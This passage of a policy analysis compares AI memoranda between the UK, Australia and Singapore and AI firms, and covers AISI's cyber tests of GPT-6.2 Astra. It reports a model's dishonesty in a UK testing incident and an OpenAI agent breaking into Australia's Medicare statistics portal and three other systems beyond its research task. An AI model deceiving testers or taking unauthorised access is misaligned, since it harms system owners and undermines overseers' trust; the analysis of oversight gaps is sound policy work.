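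Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's report and called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty. AISI is also giving the records to METR, an independent evaluation group, for further review. These steps fit the 2025 memorandum's clause on understanding and mitigating risks, though the clause required far less of Anthropic. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5, so the findings could not affect its original release.

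### The GPT-6 tests

The December report concerns a model that AISI did see before the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI staff tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, with the cyber safeguards off. Early access without safeguards is the most useful combination for a tester. OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the end of testing.

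The test was Zero Energy, the simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. In earlier networks of this kind, the designers had planted a weakness for models to find. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Zero Energy had no intentional way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
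| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, however, that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off safeguards that the public version has. The finding concerns the model's capabilities and doesn't show that a customer could use it to break into a real company.

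OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. This confirmation is useful because the public would otherwise have only OpenAI's word. But since AISI agreed with the company, the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if AISI had found the model more dangerous than the company believed. AISI published its report about two weeks after the launch, too late for public pressure to affect the release date.

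Britain benefited regardless of how OpenAI responded. Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. A government that learns early what attackers may soon be able to do can warn hospitals, banks and power companies, even if it has no influence over the model's release.

### What the public-service clauses have produced

The clearest product of the three memoranda is the planned AI assistant for GOV.UK. Anthropic describes it as "one of the first major outcomes" of the collaboration that began with its memorandum. The first version is meant to give job seekers careers advice, help them find training and direct them to the right service. It is also meant to remember earlier conversations so that users don't have to start again, though they can control what it remembers or opt out.

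The department chose to run a pilot before any wider release. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself. The company's announcement gives no price, launch date or target number of users. It is good evidence that the memorandum led to a project, but not that the assistant has helped anyone find a job.

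The OpenAI memorandum has produced less. Valliance, an AI consultancy, asked DSIT about trials under the agreement in a freedom-of-information request, and the department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials". UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported the reply in March, and Lagonsin's *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (2026) gave the same account. Valliance sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing that the government is slow to do so, but the statement that there were no trials came from the department itself.

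The reply covers only trials by one department under one document, so it leaves out some of the government's use of OpenAI's products. Claw Times, relaying a Guardian story, reports that the department cited an October 2025 agreement on ChatGPT for the Ministry of Justice when the newspaper pressed it. Officials were also using OpenAI's models before the memorandum. According to the company's announcement, they had already built a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from GOV.UK, and several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, ran on its technology. DSIT gives the example of Consult, which sorts public responses to government consultations and, the department says, does weeks of work in minutes.

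These examples make it harder to attribute later adoption to the memorandum, because departments could already buy or build with OpenAI's models before July 2025 and could have continued without it. The department ran no trials, but it broke no promise, since the memorandum commits it only to helping identify opportunities. Parliament has learned little more. When a member asked for measurable deliverables in March 2026, the minister gave none.

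### Procurement and dependence

Critics worry that a company with a memorandum will have an advantage in government procurement. The government answers this with disclaimers in the memoranda. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts each contain one rather clumsy sentence, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". The Google DeepMind text is much clearer. It states that participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition, and that neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later purchase.

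That wording deals with how officials should treat a bid. The harder problem is the advantage a company can gain before it bids. Under the same memorandum, Google DeepMind may offer engineering help to departments and to the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. Engineers who have spent months with a department will know what it needs, and its staff will know their product, so a rival could lose even if officials judge the bids fairly. The government would have to guard against this in each procurement, for instance by giving all bidders the same technical information.

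A broader worry is that Britain will depend on American companies. All three companies are American or have an American parent, and ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* discusses the OpenAI memorandum alongside the government's deals with other big technology firms. The memorandum refers several times to "sovereign" AI, meaning that Britain should keep driving AI research and take part in developing the technology. Critics find it odd to pursue this through an agreement with a company in San Francisco. Kyle answered that Britain could not get the benefits of AI "without companies like OpenAI", and that working with them would bring more of their activity to the country.

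The government can also reply that it has several suppliers and has signed a memorandum with Cohere, which is Canadian. The plan for civil servants to maintain the GOV.UK assistant is a more practical safeguard. It would reduce the government's reliance on Anthropic's engineers, but the assistant would still run on Claude. To switch to another company's model, officials would have to retest the whole service and probably rewrite parts of it. The difficulty of switching depends on design choices and contract terms that the memorandum does not cover.

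AISI also has a dependence problem, because it is part of DSIT. The same secretary of state is responsible for attracting investment from AI companies, encouraging departments to use their products and overseeing AISI's tests of their models. A minister hoping for a new data centre might want a critical report delayed. The 2026 reports suggest that this has not stopped AISI from publishing embarrassing findings about two companies that had signed memoranda with DSIT, but it would have no comparable legal protection under a less tolerant minister.

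## Australia: what the text says and what was announced

Australia's government signed its agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, while it was still setting up its AI safety institute. Britain's institute had been testing models for about a year before ministers signed their first memorandum. The Australian text has no clause on testing models, but Anthropic announced the same day that it would take part in joint safety evaluations with the new institute. Eleven weeks later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September.

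### Clause by clause

The Australian Government's memorandum has five numbered parts and a closing paragraph. Several of its clauses have no subject or main verb, and clause 1.4 establishes who will act on them and how firmly they commit: both parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts in the following ways". Clause 2.1, for example, begins "Technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions", names Australia's AI Safety Institute as one of them, and then states the purpose. Clause 3.1 on economic data, clause 4.1 on forecasting infrastructure needs and clause 5.1 on startups and training also depend on clause 1.4.

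Clause 2.1 is meant to build a shared understanding of AI capabilities, opportunities and risks that matter for safety and national security. A series of good briefings could achieve that. The word "collaborations" is broader and could cover joint testing if both sides wanted it to. But the clause doesn't mention evaluations or access to a model, before or after release, so Anthropic could decline both without departing from the text. In clause 2.2, the company "will also explore" expanding its presence in Australia and working with universities there, including on safety research.

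Clause 1.3 is the best evidence of what Anthropic hoped to gain. In it, the company is "committed to upholding Australia's laws and values" in order to keep a "strong social licence for investment". Social licence is the public acceptance that a project needs on top of its legal permits. Anthropic has to obey Australian law anyway, so its interest in investment is more informative than the commitment itself. The company also had some use for a friendly government that spring. *'Better world'*, a report by Wong and Shteyman for the news agency AAP, notes that Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the US Department of Defense, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. Whether this affected the agreement's timing is unknown.

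The firmest commitment is clause 3.3, under which Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers, which ministers had published nine days earlier. Rintoul, in *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government*, explains that the government will give priority to proposals that use clean energy, hire Australians and do no harm to the communities around them. The expectations are not law, but they describe how the government will treat large proposals, so it might give low priority to a data centre proposal from a company that ignored them. Clause 3.3 therefore has a plausible penalty, unlike the rest of the memorandum, though the penalty comes from outside the text.

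It also means Anthropic conceded little, because it would have had to meet the expectations anyway to get priority. When it signed, it was preparing to open a Sydney office and was only "exploring" investments in data centres. The clause also leaves open whether "its Australian operations" would include a data centre that Anthropic rents from another firm.

The other clauses make weaker commitments. On energy, Anthropic "recognises the importance" of expanding supply and "welcomes opportunities" to talk to the government about planning. In clause 5.2 it "intends to take steps towards ensuring benefits" for local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure, which stops well short of promising access. Under the same clause it "will" promote workers' skills, but one training course would satisfy that commitment. Clause 5.3, on work with the public service, includes the ambitious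 aim of "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values", but only in a list of things to explore.

The government makes no specific commitment to Anthropic. No clause requires action from the Commonwealth (the federal government) alone. Under the closing paragraph, the agreement has no legal effect and gives no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The British texts also rule out preferential treatment in procurement. The same paragraph leaves the government free to deal with other companies on similar terms. The agreement has no expiry date, no duty to report progress and no clause on incident sharing. It commits both sides to little, and a minister who later wanted to hold Anthropic to something could point to little other than clause 3.3.

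### Three accounts of the same agreement

Anthropic described the agreement in firmer terms than the memorandum it had just signed. In its announcement, it presented a commitment to work with the safety institute as central to the memorandum, and said it would share its findings on new models' capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". The government's account, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026), follows the text more closely on safety but departs from it on investment.

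| Subject | Memorandum | Company's announcement | Ministers' release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" | A "commitment" to work with it | An "intent" to work with it on understanding capabilities |
| Joint evaluations | Absent | Promised | Absent |
| Sharing findings on model risks | Absent; a "shared understanding" of risks is the aim | Promised | Absent |
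| Early access to models | Absent | Mentioned for the US, UK and Japan | Absent |
| Data on how people use Claude | Both sides will draw on it | Anthropic will share it | Absent |
| Data-centre expectations | Anthropic "will align" its operations | Any investment would be in line with them | A "commitment" covering future operations |
| Investment in energy | Anthropic welcomes talks on planning | "Exploring" | "Securing investment" in the grid |
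| Sums of money | None | A$3 million in credits for research; up to US$50,000 in credits per startup | None |
| Lack of legal effect | Stated | Absent | Absent |

Anthropic's sentence on evaluations does better on the five questions than anything in the memorandum's safety section. It has a named actor and the verb "will", and an outsider could in principle check whether a joint evaluation had taken place. It gives no date and does not specify whether the institute would see models before release or with safeguards removed. Anthropic writes that the arrangement "mirrors" those it has with institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where governments have had "early access". The comparison suggests early access for Australia, but Anthropic does not promise it.

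In Australia, Anthropic made the larger claim about testing, whereas in Britain the minister oversold the OpenAI memorandum and the company's summary was more accurate. Anthropic's claim was not empty, because it concerned Anthropic's own future conduct and Anthropic has done this kind of work elsewhere.

 

The company probably meant to run evaluations, and the two sides probably left them out of the text because the institute was not ready or because neither side wanted to settle the terms. But the Australian government did not sign the announcement. If a later chief executive dropped the practice, ministers would have no document of their own that committed the company to it.

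Press reports dropped the distinction almost at once. Wong and Shteyman reported that Anthropic would take part in evaluations "under the agreement", so their readers would have assumed the promise was in the signed text. In the ministers' release, Ayres spoke of the two sides "securing investment into Australia's energy grid", but the memorandum contains only an offer to discuss planning.

Rintoul went further and called the agreement a "multi-billion dollar deal", without giving a figure. The only sums that Anthropic announced are A$3 million in credits, shared among four research institutions, and credits of up to about A$72,000 for each startup. To reach even A$2 billion, the company would have to give the maximum to more than 27,000 startups. Wong and Shteyman mention other investments that were in the news, a A$20 billion data-centre deal with Amazon from 2025 and a plan for A$51 billion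 of projects in New South Wales, which may have influenced Rintoul's phrase.

### Could a separate arrangement fill the gap?

The memorandum's closing paragraph allows the parties to "establish separate arrangements" on specific areas of collaboration. Testing terms could go in one of these, as in Britain. An institute may have good reasons to keep some of the terms confidential, such as those describing how it protects an unreleased model from theft.

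Australia cannot count on getting a separate arrangement. The sentence on such arrangements uses "may", and the same paragraph says the memorandum does not commit either party to any future arrangement. Nothing in the memorandum requires the two sides to publish one. To match what Anthropic announced, a separate document would have to name the kinds of model it covers and provide for evaluations. To give Australia any influence over a release, it would also have to require testing before launch and allow enough days for it. Without permission to publish, it would be of little use to the public.

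Testing also requires staff who can do it. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), from the month of the signing, lists "establishing" the institute among the things the government was doing about AI. The partner that clause 2.1 named for Anthropic was therefore still being set up. By September the institute was established enough to help with a government review of the OpenAI breach. However, that is policy work, and it does not show that the institute's staff could assess what an unreleased model can do in three days, as their British colleagues did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A memorandum with the British government on sharing expertise may help them develop that ability.

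Wong and Shteyman quote two criticisms that Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, made on the day of the signing. He said that Australia should put real funding into AI instead of relying on a non-binding memorandum, and that safe models from Anthropic would not be enough if those from Google, OpenAI and everyone else were unsafe.

### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, a federal agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service was a website where researchers could look up total spending on treatments and medicines. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, reached parts of the site that were not public.

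Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of who knew what, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

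| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after looking back through "billions" of runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
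| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

Reports differ on the first date. The break-in happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese gave the date as 18 June. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story that is also the source for the last two rows, gives 18 July. This is presumably an error, because a later Associated Press story, ABC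 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), gives the month as June.

The public disclosure came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. The Australian government had the information for the remaining 14 days, and for nine of them it stayed within Services Australia.

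The harm was small. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. According to Bot Mutiny's digest of Guardian and Reuters coverage, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the agent also accessed three other systems.

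A smaller state ought to worry more about how much the Australian government depended on OpenAI for the facts. Australian security agencies had not detected the intrusion. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email. Australia might still not know about the intrusion if OpenAI had not searched its old records and reported what it found.

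The form of the notice made things worse. OpenAI emailed a public inbox about a "security vulnerability", much as an outside researcher would after finding a bug in a website. But OpenAI's own system had used the bug to get in, so the company should have notified someone more senior. The email did disclose that one of OpenAI's models had exploited the weakness, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A duty officer who read it closely on the first morning could have raised the alarm.

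### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

No agreement requiring OpenAI to notify the Australian government has come to light, and ministers' reactions suggest that there was none. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. If OpenAI had also broken a written undertaking, he would have had every reason to mention it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that as of late November companies generally decided how, when and what to report after an incident of this kind.

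OpenAI did have an agreement with one Australian government by then, a memorandum signed with the state of South Australia in August 2026. Medicare is a federal scheme, so a memorandum with a state would be unlikely to include a duty to warn Services Australia. The timing is still awkward, because OpenAI signed it in the same month that its security team had on record a break-in at another Australian government. The staff who negotiated the memorandum may well not have known about the break-in, since large companies often keep security work separate from government relations.

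The April memorandum would not have required Anthropic to disclose the incident if the agent had been its own. Clause 2.1 covers emerging capabilities and risks in general, so a company could hold regular technical exchanges for years without mentioning a particular incident. This matters because Anthropic has since disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

The memorandum might have been useful as a source of contacts. A company whose researchers meet the safety institute every few months knows whom to call there, and that person would understand why an agent breaking into a website on its own initiative is more serious than an ordinary bug. In September the institute learned of the breach only after the news had passed up through Services Australia, which took nine days. A phone call to the institute would have saved those nine days, but not the 29 before them. Such contacts are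 perhaps the best argument for soft agreements, but they help only if the company wants to make the call.

### What the review found and what the government proposed

In September the government commissioned a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It published only the recommendations at first, but the full review is now public as PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

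The review found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" but its engagement since then constructive. It also criticized the government, which had good procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them for a novel incident of this sort. Nobody was sure how novel the incident was, so the government as a whole did not consider the wider implications early on. This uncertainty and the unsuitable procedures explain the nine days better than carelessness would.

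Recommendation 3, the most relevant to incident sharing, is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misbehaviour by models as well as cyber incidents. Accepting it would commit the government only to considering such reporting. Headlines were firmer, such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). That headline has some basis, because Albanese went beyond the review that day and announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties", with legislation to follow in 2027.

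Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies. Two of them, to notify the government rapidly of incidents and to allow independent evaluation of models, correspond closely to gaps in the Anthropic memorandum. In April, Australia had only Anthropic's announcement on evaluation, whereas a law would bind every company. The announcement did not mention incidents, so a duty to report them would be new. Neither duty is in force, and a company could still satisfy a duty to allow "independent evaluation" by letting a consultant use the public version of its model.

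Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension. Recommendation 4 calls on the government to look at ways to encourage timely reports, including of near misses, for example by limiting how officials may use what a company discloses. Recommendation 8 calls for options for criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's own model. A company's lawyers would want to know which of the two applied before allowing a report. The two can coexist if companies that report promptly are protected and those that conceal incidents are not, but the drafting would have to make that very clear. Walsh favours criminal liability for the people in charge, arguing that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach.

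Recommendation 2 shows Australia's bargaining position most clearly. In it, PM&C advises the government to keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country "in order to maximise leverage" with them. This does give the government some leverage, because a regulator can more easily reach a company that has staff and buildings nearby, and a company that wants to build there needs permits and electricity. But the companies gain leverage too, because a government that has spent two years seeking an investment will not want to lose it.

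Australia has most to offer AI companies in data centres. *Australia steps up response to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the breach increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals and of the companies' social licence, which Anthropic had agreed to maintain. Rintoul describes the March 2026 expectations as concerning energy, jobs and the effect on local communities. Without a new law, ministers could also expect companies that want priority to report incidents promptly or give the safety institute access. This would only work on companies that want to build in Australia, and OpenAI's agent did not need to be in the country to get into the Medicare portal.

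A reporting law would cover more, but it has to define what counts as an incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cites a recent incident that California's rules missed. When OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, state officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The Medicare breach exposed no personal data and did little damage, so a threshold based on harm could easily miss it too. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it.

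## Singapore: agreements with four companies

Between May and October 2026, Singapore signed memoranda with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. It had more to bargain with than Australia. Its safety institute was already testing models with foreign counterparts, and its sovereign wealth fund is one of Anthropic's main financial backers. Yet at the last of the four signings, Anthropic's regional policy head said Singapore gets no priority access to the company's unreleased models.

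The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) signed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and leads the one with Google. Microsoft's agreement is with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms and does much of the government's work on AI testing.

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the four agreements. Public information comes from press releases for the first two, press accounts of a joint statement for Microsoft's, and the company's description and a press conference for Anthropic's. Any of the agreements may therefore contain an unannounced expiry date, disclaimer or term on publishing test results. The table shows what the two sides have announced.

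| Agreement | Money | Jobs | Access to models | Exchange and joint work | Only explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 May | More than S$300 million, with no timeframe | More than 200 technical roles "over the next few years" | Use of products such as Codex, a coding tool | Training for engineers and teachers | Accelerator programmes for startups |
| Google, May | No sum | No number | Use of research and classroom tools | Trials of AI agents; safety benchmarks in several languages | AI assistance for doctors |
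| Microsoft, 12 June | No sum | No number | None yet | Research and information on AI safety | A framework for governments' access to frontier models |
| Anthropic, 14 October | No sum | No number | No priority access before release | Evaluation, testing standards, incident response, data on AI use | – |

### OpenAI's money and jobs

MDDI values OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million (about US$235 million). That is far more than the A$3 million in research credits that Anthropic announced in Australia. But OpenAI gave no timeframe for the money, as the Economic Development Board (EDB) points out in an overview of AI centres in Singapore. Without a timeframe, nobody can tell in any given year whether the company is behind.

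The purpose of the money is also unclear. EDB describes it as a commitment to establish an Applied AI Lab, OpenAI's first outside the United States. OpenAI (2026) describes it as funding for the whole initiative, including training and help for small businesses. Neither breaks the total down into wages, equipment, grants and credits for OpenAI's products. Wages alone could use up most of it. If an engineer costs the company S$300,000 a year, 200 of them would cost S$300 million over five years.

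OpenAI set a number for the jobs it promised but only a loose date for creating them. It says it will create more than 200 technical roles, while MDDI describes expanding a team "to more than 200 roles", which would include existing members. Chng Kai Fong, the ministry's permanent secretary, welcomed the partnership as "securing good jobs for Singaporeans", but OpenAI promised only that the roles would be in Singapore, and it could fill many of them with foreigners.

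Most of the new staff will be forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to get AI systems running there. Hospitals, banks and ministries may gain a lot from them. OpenAI also gains, because each successful project is likely to result in a customer for its models.

The two announcements also differ on smaller items. MDDI lists accelerator programmes for startups among the initiatives it is developing with OpenAI, but OpenAI says it is only "exploring" them. Both sides are firmer about a training course for forward-deployed engineers, which OpenAI "will launch". Neither announcement mentions testing OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities or giving the safety institute information about them. From the outside, this appears to be purely a deployment agreement, meaning one about using a company's products.

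### What Google and Microsoft agreed to test

Google's agreement is also mostly about deployment, but it includes some testing. The government announced it at the same conference as OpenAI's. Google and MDDI's *Singapore and Google partner to accelerate AI for good* describes a National AI Partnership that builds on a 2022 memorandum. Parts of the partnership were already in place, such as AI features in the software that teachers use from primary school to junior college. Google DeepMind is to train local scientists to use its research tools, but it is only "exploring a collaboration" with public hospitals on AI that assists doctors. The public research agency A*STAR plans to give its staff AI tools that run on Google's cloud, so A*STAR is presumably a paying customer.

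The testing concerns AI agents that operate a computer much as a person does. According to ATxSG and IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), Google and three government agencies began trying out such agents in August 2025, nine months before the new agreement. The tasks included testing software and applying for social assistance, and the partners published their findings in a joint white paper. Trials like these help a government decide whether an agent is ready to handle benefit claims. But Google helped write the conclusions about its own kind of product. The trials were also about deploying agents, so they gave Singapore no say over a model's release.

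Google DeepMind is also working with IMDA and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, on safety tests that cover several languages and media. This may prove more useful in the long run, because once a benchmark exists, IMDA can run it on any model the public can use without asking the developer for special access.

Of the four agreements, only Microsoft's is known to address how a government gets to test frontier models, and its wording is cautious. TechNode Global lists "developing a policy framework for trusted access" as one of the agreement's three areas of work, but later says the parties agreed to "explore a framework" for access by governments and by operators of infrastructure such as power grids. They plan to produce a white paper on what those users need and what developers have to consider. It has no announced deadline, and Microsoft could help write it without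 giving Singapore access to any model.

Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, calls Microsoft's agreements with the British and American institutes "similar". As announced, the American agreement goes further, because it supports government evaluation of Microsoft's models before release. Lee also notes that Microsoft is not a leading developer in the way Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. IMDA answers that Microsoft has its own models and sells access to many others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud platform. This access is useful for testing models already on sale, but Microsoft would presumably need the developer's permission to test another company's unreleased model.

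"Access" can also serve two purposes. A safety institute wants early access to find out what a model might do and whether its safeguards hold, while a bank or power company wants to use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. IMDA had the second purpose in mind when it told Lee that earlier access would let "trusted partners" strengthen their defences, as with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected firms. Such access could make Singapore safer, but these companies would not be judging whether Anthropic should release the model.

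### Anthropic: evaluation without early access

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, signed the memorandum with Chng on 14 October, the day the company opened its Singapore office. According to the company's description, relayed in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic plans to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's testing bodies about how to evaluate models, which standards the tests should meet and how to handle incidents. It also offered help with skills and data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude.

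News reports made the exchanges on evaluation sound more hands-on. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, writes that the company had pledged exchanges with the government "to evaluate" its models. An exchange *on* evaluation could be meetings in which each side explains its methods. Mann encouraged the more hands-on reading at the launch, saying that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", and that working with safety institutes, including Singapore's, helps it find out. That work is most useful before a model is released.

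At a press conference the same day, Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific, clarified that the memorandum covers testing and evaluation but gives no priority access to frontier models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Koh reports a broader statement, that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased Anthropic models under this agreement or any other. Any organisation, in Singapore or elsewhere, can apply to the company's cyber verification programme.

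This is the clearest public statement on access that any of the four companies has made about Singapore. It and Anthropic's description of the memorandum imply that Singapore's institute will test Anthropic's models after customers have them. Such tests can find faults and lead to fixes, but they come too late to affect the launch. The institute could run some of them through the public interface without a memorandum. The agreement might also give it access to a version without safeguards or help from Anthropic's engineers, but Anthropic has announced neither.

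The verification programme does not make up the difference. Judging by the programme's name, Anthropic checks who applicants are and why they want its cyber tools. A Singaporean agency would apply on the same terms as a private security firm, and Anthropic would decide whether to accept it. The programme also seems to be for people who want to use the models for security work, not for government testers assessing the models.

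In Britain, by contrast, Google DeepMind has promised the national institute "priority technical access" in a memorandum. When Anthropic announced its Australian arrangement, it compared it to those with countries whose institutes have had early access. Sellitto's answer should make Australian officials more careful about relying on that comparison, since Anthropic evidently doesn't think that an agreement on technical exchange includes early access. To its credit, the company told Singaporean reporters this on the day of the signing.

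The office brings little testing capacity to Singapore. Koh counted 12 local vacancies on the day it opened, in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, and the company would not disclose its planned headcount. Young and Yeo report that the company has no plans for now to do research there. It wants to bring its frontier models "on soil", which presumably means running them on computers in Singapore, but Mann gave no date. This would benefit banks and government agencies that must keep data in the country.

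### What Singapore has to offer

Singapore has spent years building expertise in testing AI. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that brings together specialist testing firms and companies deploying generative AI. Singapore also published a joint report with Japan on testing language models in different languages. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* describes a 2024 agreement under which Singapore and Britain are to develop safety tests together.

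The work on languages is probably the most distinctive part of these agreements. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Malay, and a developer in San Francisco has fewer people who can check its answers in Malay. Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, including on a project that searched its models for weaknesses in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. The Google and Microsoft agreements also cover multilingual safety. The companies clearly find this work useful, and they can get Singapore's help by sharing models already on sale.

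Much of Singapore's other testing concerns applications, such as a bank's chatbot, which a tester can examine without early access to the next model. This fits the government's preference, as ATxSG and IMDA describe it, for developing governance frameworks with industry over "top-down" regulation. Companies like the resulting tools and may use them voluntarily, but the tools give the government no power to demand a model. Britain's institute has no such power either, but its record of defeating safeguards gives companies a stronger reason to grant it early access.

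Singapore also uses Claude heavily for its size. *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* (Ang, 2026) reports that the country ranks second of 121, behind Australia, in Anthropic's population-adjusted ranking of Claude usage. Koh puts Singapore's use at nearly six times what its population would predict. With about six million people, it therefore uses Claude roughly as much as a typical country of 35 million. That makes it a valuable market for its size, but Anthropic could do without it.

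More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the state agency that builds Singapore's digital services, use Claude Code to write and maintain software. A large public customer can demand terms that a ministry signing a memorandum cannot, because it can put them in a contract and refuse to renew. GovTech's contracts may already require Anthropic to report security incidents, though no such term is public. A right to test models before release would be unusual in a software purchase, and the agency's programmers might object if the government threatened to take away a tool they relied on.

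Singapore's most unusual asset is a shareholding in Anthropic, held through GIC, the sovereign wealth fund that manages much of the country's reserves. GIC first invested in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round, and led another round, worth US$30 billion, in February 2026. Macquarie, whose asset-management arm is working with GIC and Anthropic on data centres, says GIC has since become an infrastructure partner. Constantin says GIC is also rolling out Claude among its own staff.

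An investor that leads a funding round normally has a large part in negotiating the terms. In February, eight months before the memorandum, the Singaporean state investor GIC could therefore have asked Anthropic for something and walked away if it refused. California's attorney general got firm commitments from OpenAI at a comparable moment. There is no sign that GIC asked for testing rights, and it had good reasons not to. Its job is to earn a return, and other companies might turn down its money if they thought policy demands came with it. It also had less leverage than the attorney general, because Anthropic had other investors ready to fund it, whereas OpenAI could not turn to a different attorney general.

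The shareholding gives the government a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which could even discourage tough testing. Koh reports that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could value it at up to US$2 trillion, so a damaging finding by Singapore's safety institute might cost the state a lot of money. Nothing suggests that GIC has tried to influence the institute, whose work is separate from the fund's, but the institute's results on Claude would be easier to trust if the agreement guaranteed its right to publish them. Constantin cites a Reuters report, from the day before the signing, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers disclose.

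None of these assets has given Singapore a publicly known right to test a model before release. Singapore may have judged that it didn't need one, because it can read the British and American institutes' results and focus its own work on languages and applications. This division of labour makes sense for a small country as long as the larger institutes keep publishing, but the American centre has largely stopped doing so.

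### Ministers ask for more

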